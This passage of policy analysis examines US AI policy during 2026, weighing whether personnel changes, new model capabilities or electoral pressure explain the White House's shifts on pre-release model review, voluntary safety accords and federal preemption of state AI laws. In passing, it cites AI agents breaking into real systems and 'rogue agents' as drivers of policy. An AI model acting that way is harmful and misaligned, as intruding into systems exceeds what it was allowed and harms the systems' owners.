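Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though the elections could bring a federal standard. Democrats' most obvious alternative to the June draft would be a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would preserve Illinois's audits and address Carson's complaint about a ceiling. But it would remove most of what the administration and the industry want from a federal law, so the president, who has demanded a single standard, would have little reason to sign it.

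Smith also reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. If investors sold because they expected tighter AI rules from Democrats, they at least thought party control mattered. But they could have been just as worried about Democrats' plans for data centres.

### Loss of influence or new capabilities

The argument that the coalition lost influence rests mostly on changes in personnel. Sriram Krishnan, the other main architect of the administration's AI policy, was preparing to leave in June, and power passed to Bessent, Lutnick and Wiles, who were not Silicon Valley investors. Bessent took Mythos seriously and reportedly wanted the May order signed. If Sacks had still been running AI policy every day, the White House might never have drafted the order.

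But Sacks still stopped the order with a phone call eight weeks after he left. The coalition kept its access to the president, though it had lost its formal position. The partisan-turnover explanation predicts that safety rules return when the coalition weakens. 2026 was a poor test of that prediction because the coalition weakened only partly, and the only binding rules to return were export controls on one company.

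New AI capabilities explain the timing better than Sacks's departure does. CSIS found that the White House first explored pre-release model reviews after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and the September accord came after AI agents had broken into real systems. Cruz's change of emphasis also fits this explanation, because he did not work for the White House and Sacks's departure gave him no obvious reason to negotiate a duty of care.

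This explanation is also incomplete. Mythos had been known for more than six weeks when Trump refused to sign the order on May 21. By the time he signed it on June 2, the risk had hardly changed, but the period of government access had shrunk by two thirds. Officials also treated GPT-5.5 more mildly than Mythos, but if they were responding only to capability, they should have treated two similarly capable models alike.

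Elections may also have mattered. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned about AI's existential risks, 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, when a public promise by the companies was useful to him and had no downside for him.

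The most plausible account combines the two readings. Mythos and the rogue agents put frontier safety back on the agenda, and the coalition's remaining influence helps explain why the measures stayed voluntary for nearly everyone. The Republican Party's position was less fixed than either side had assumed, since some of Trump's officials argued for compulsory review while others fought even voluntary review.

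### Continued support for preemption

The administration continued to oppose state AI laws throughout these changes. Trump did not withdraw his December order against them. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he still credited American success to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Sacks and Krishnan stepped back, but Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with them to press for federal preemption, remained in the White House.

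The push for preemption therefore did not depend on Sacks holding office. It also had supporters outside the tech-right coalition, including three House Democrats who backed a three-year version in June. The terms changed during 2026, and by September Republican leaders in the Senate were discussing preemption together with a federal power to keep unsafe models off the market.
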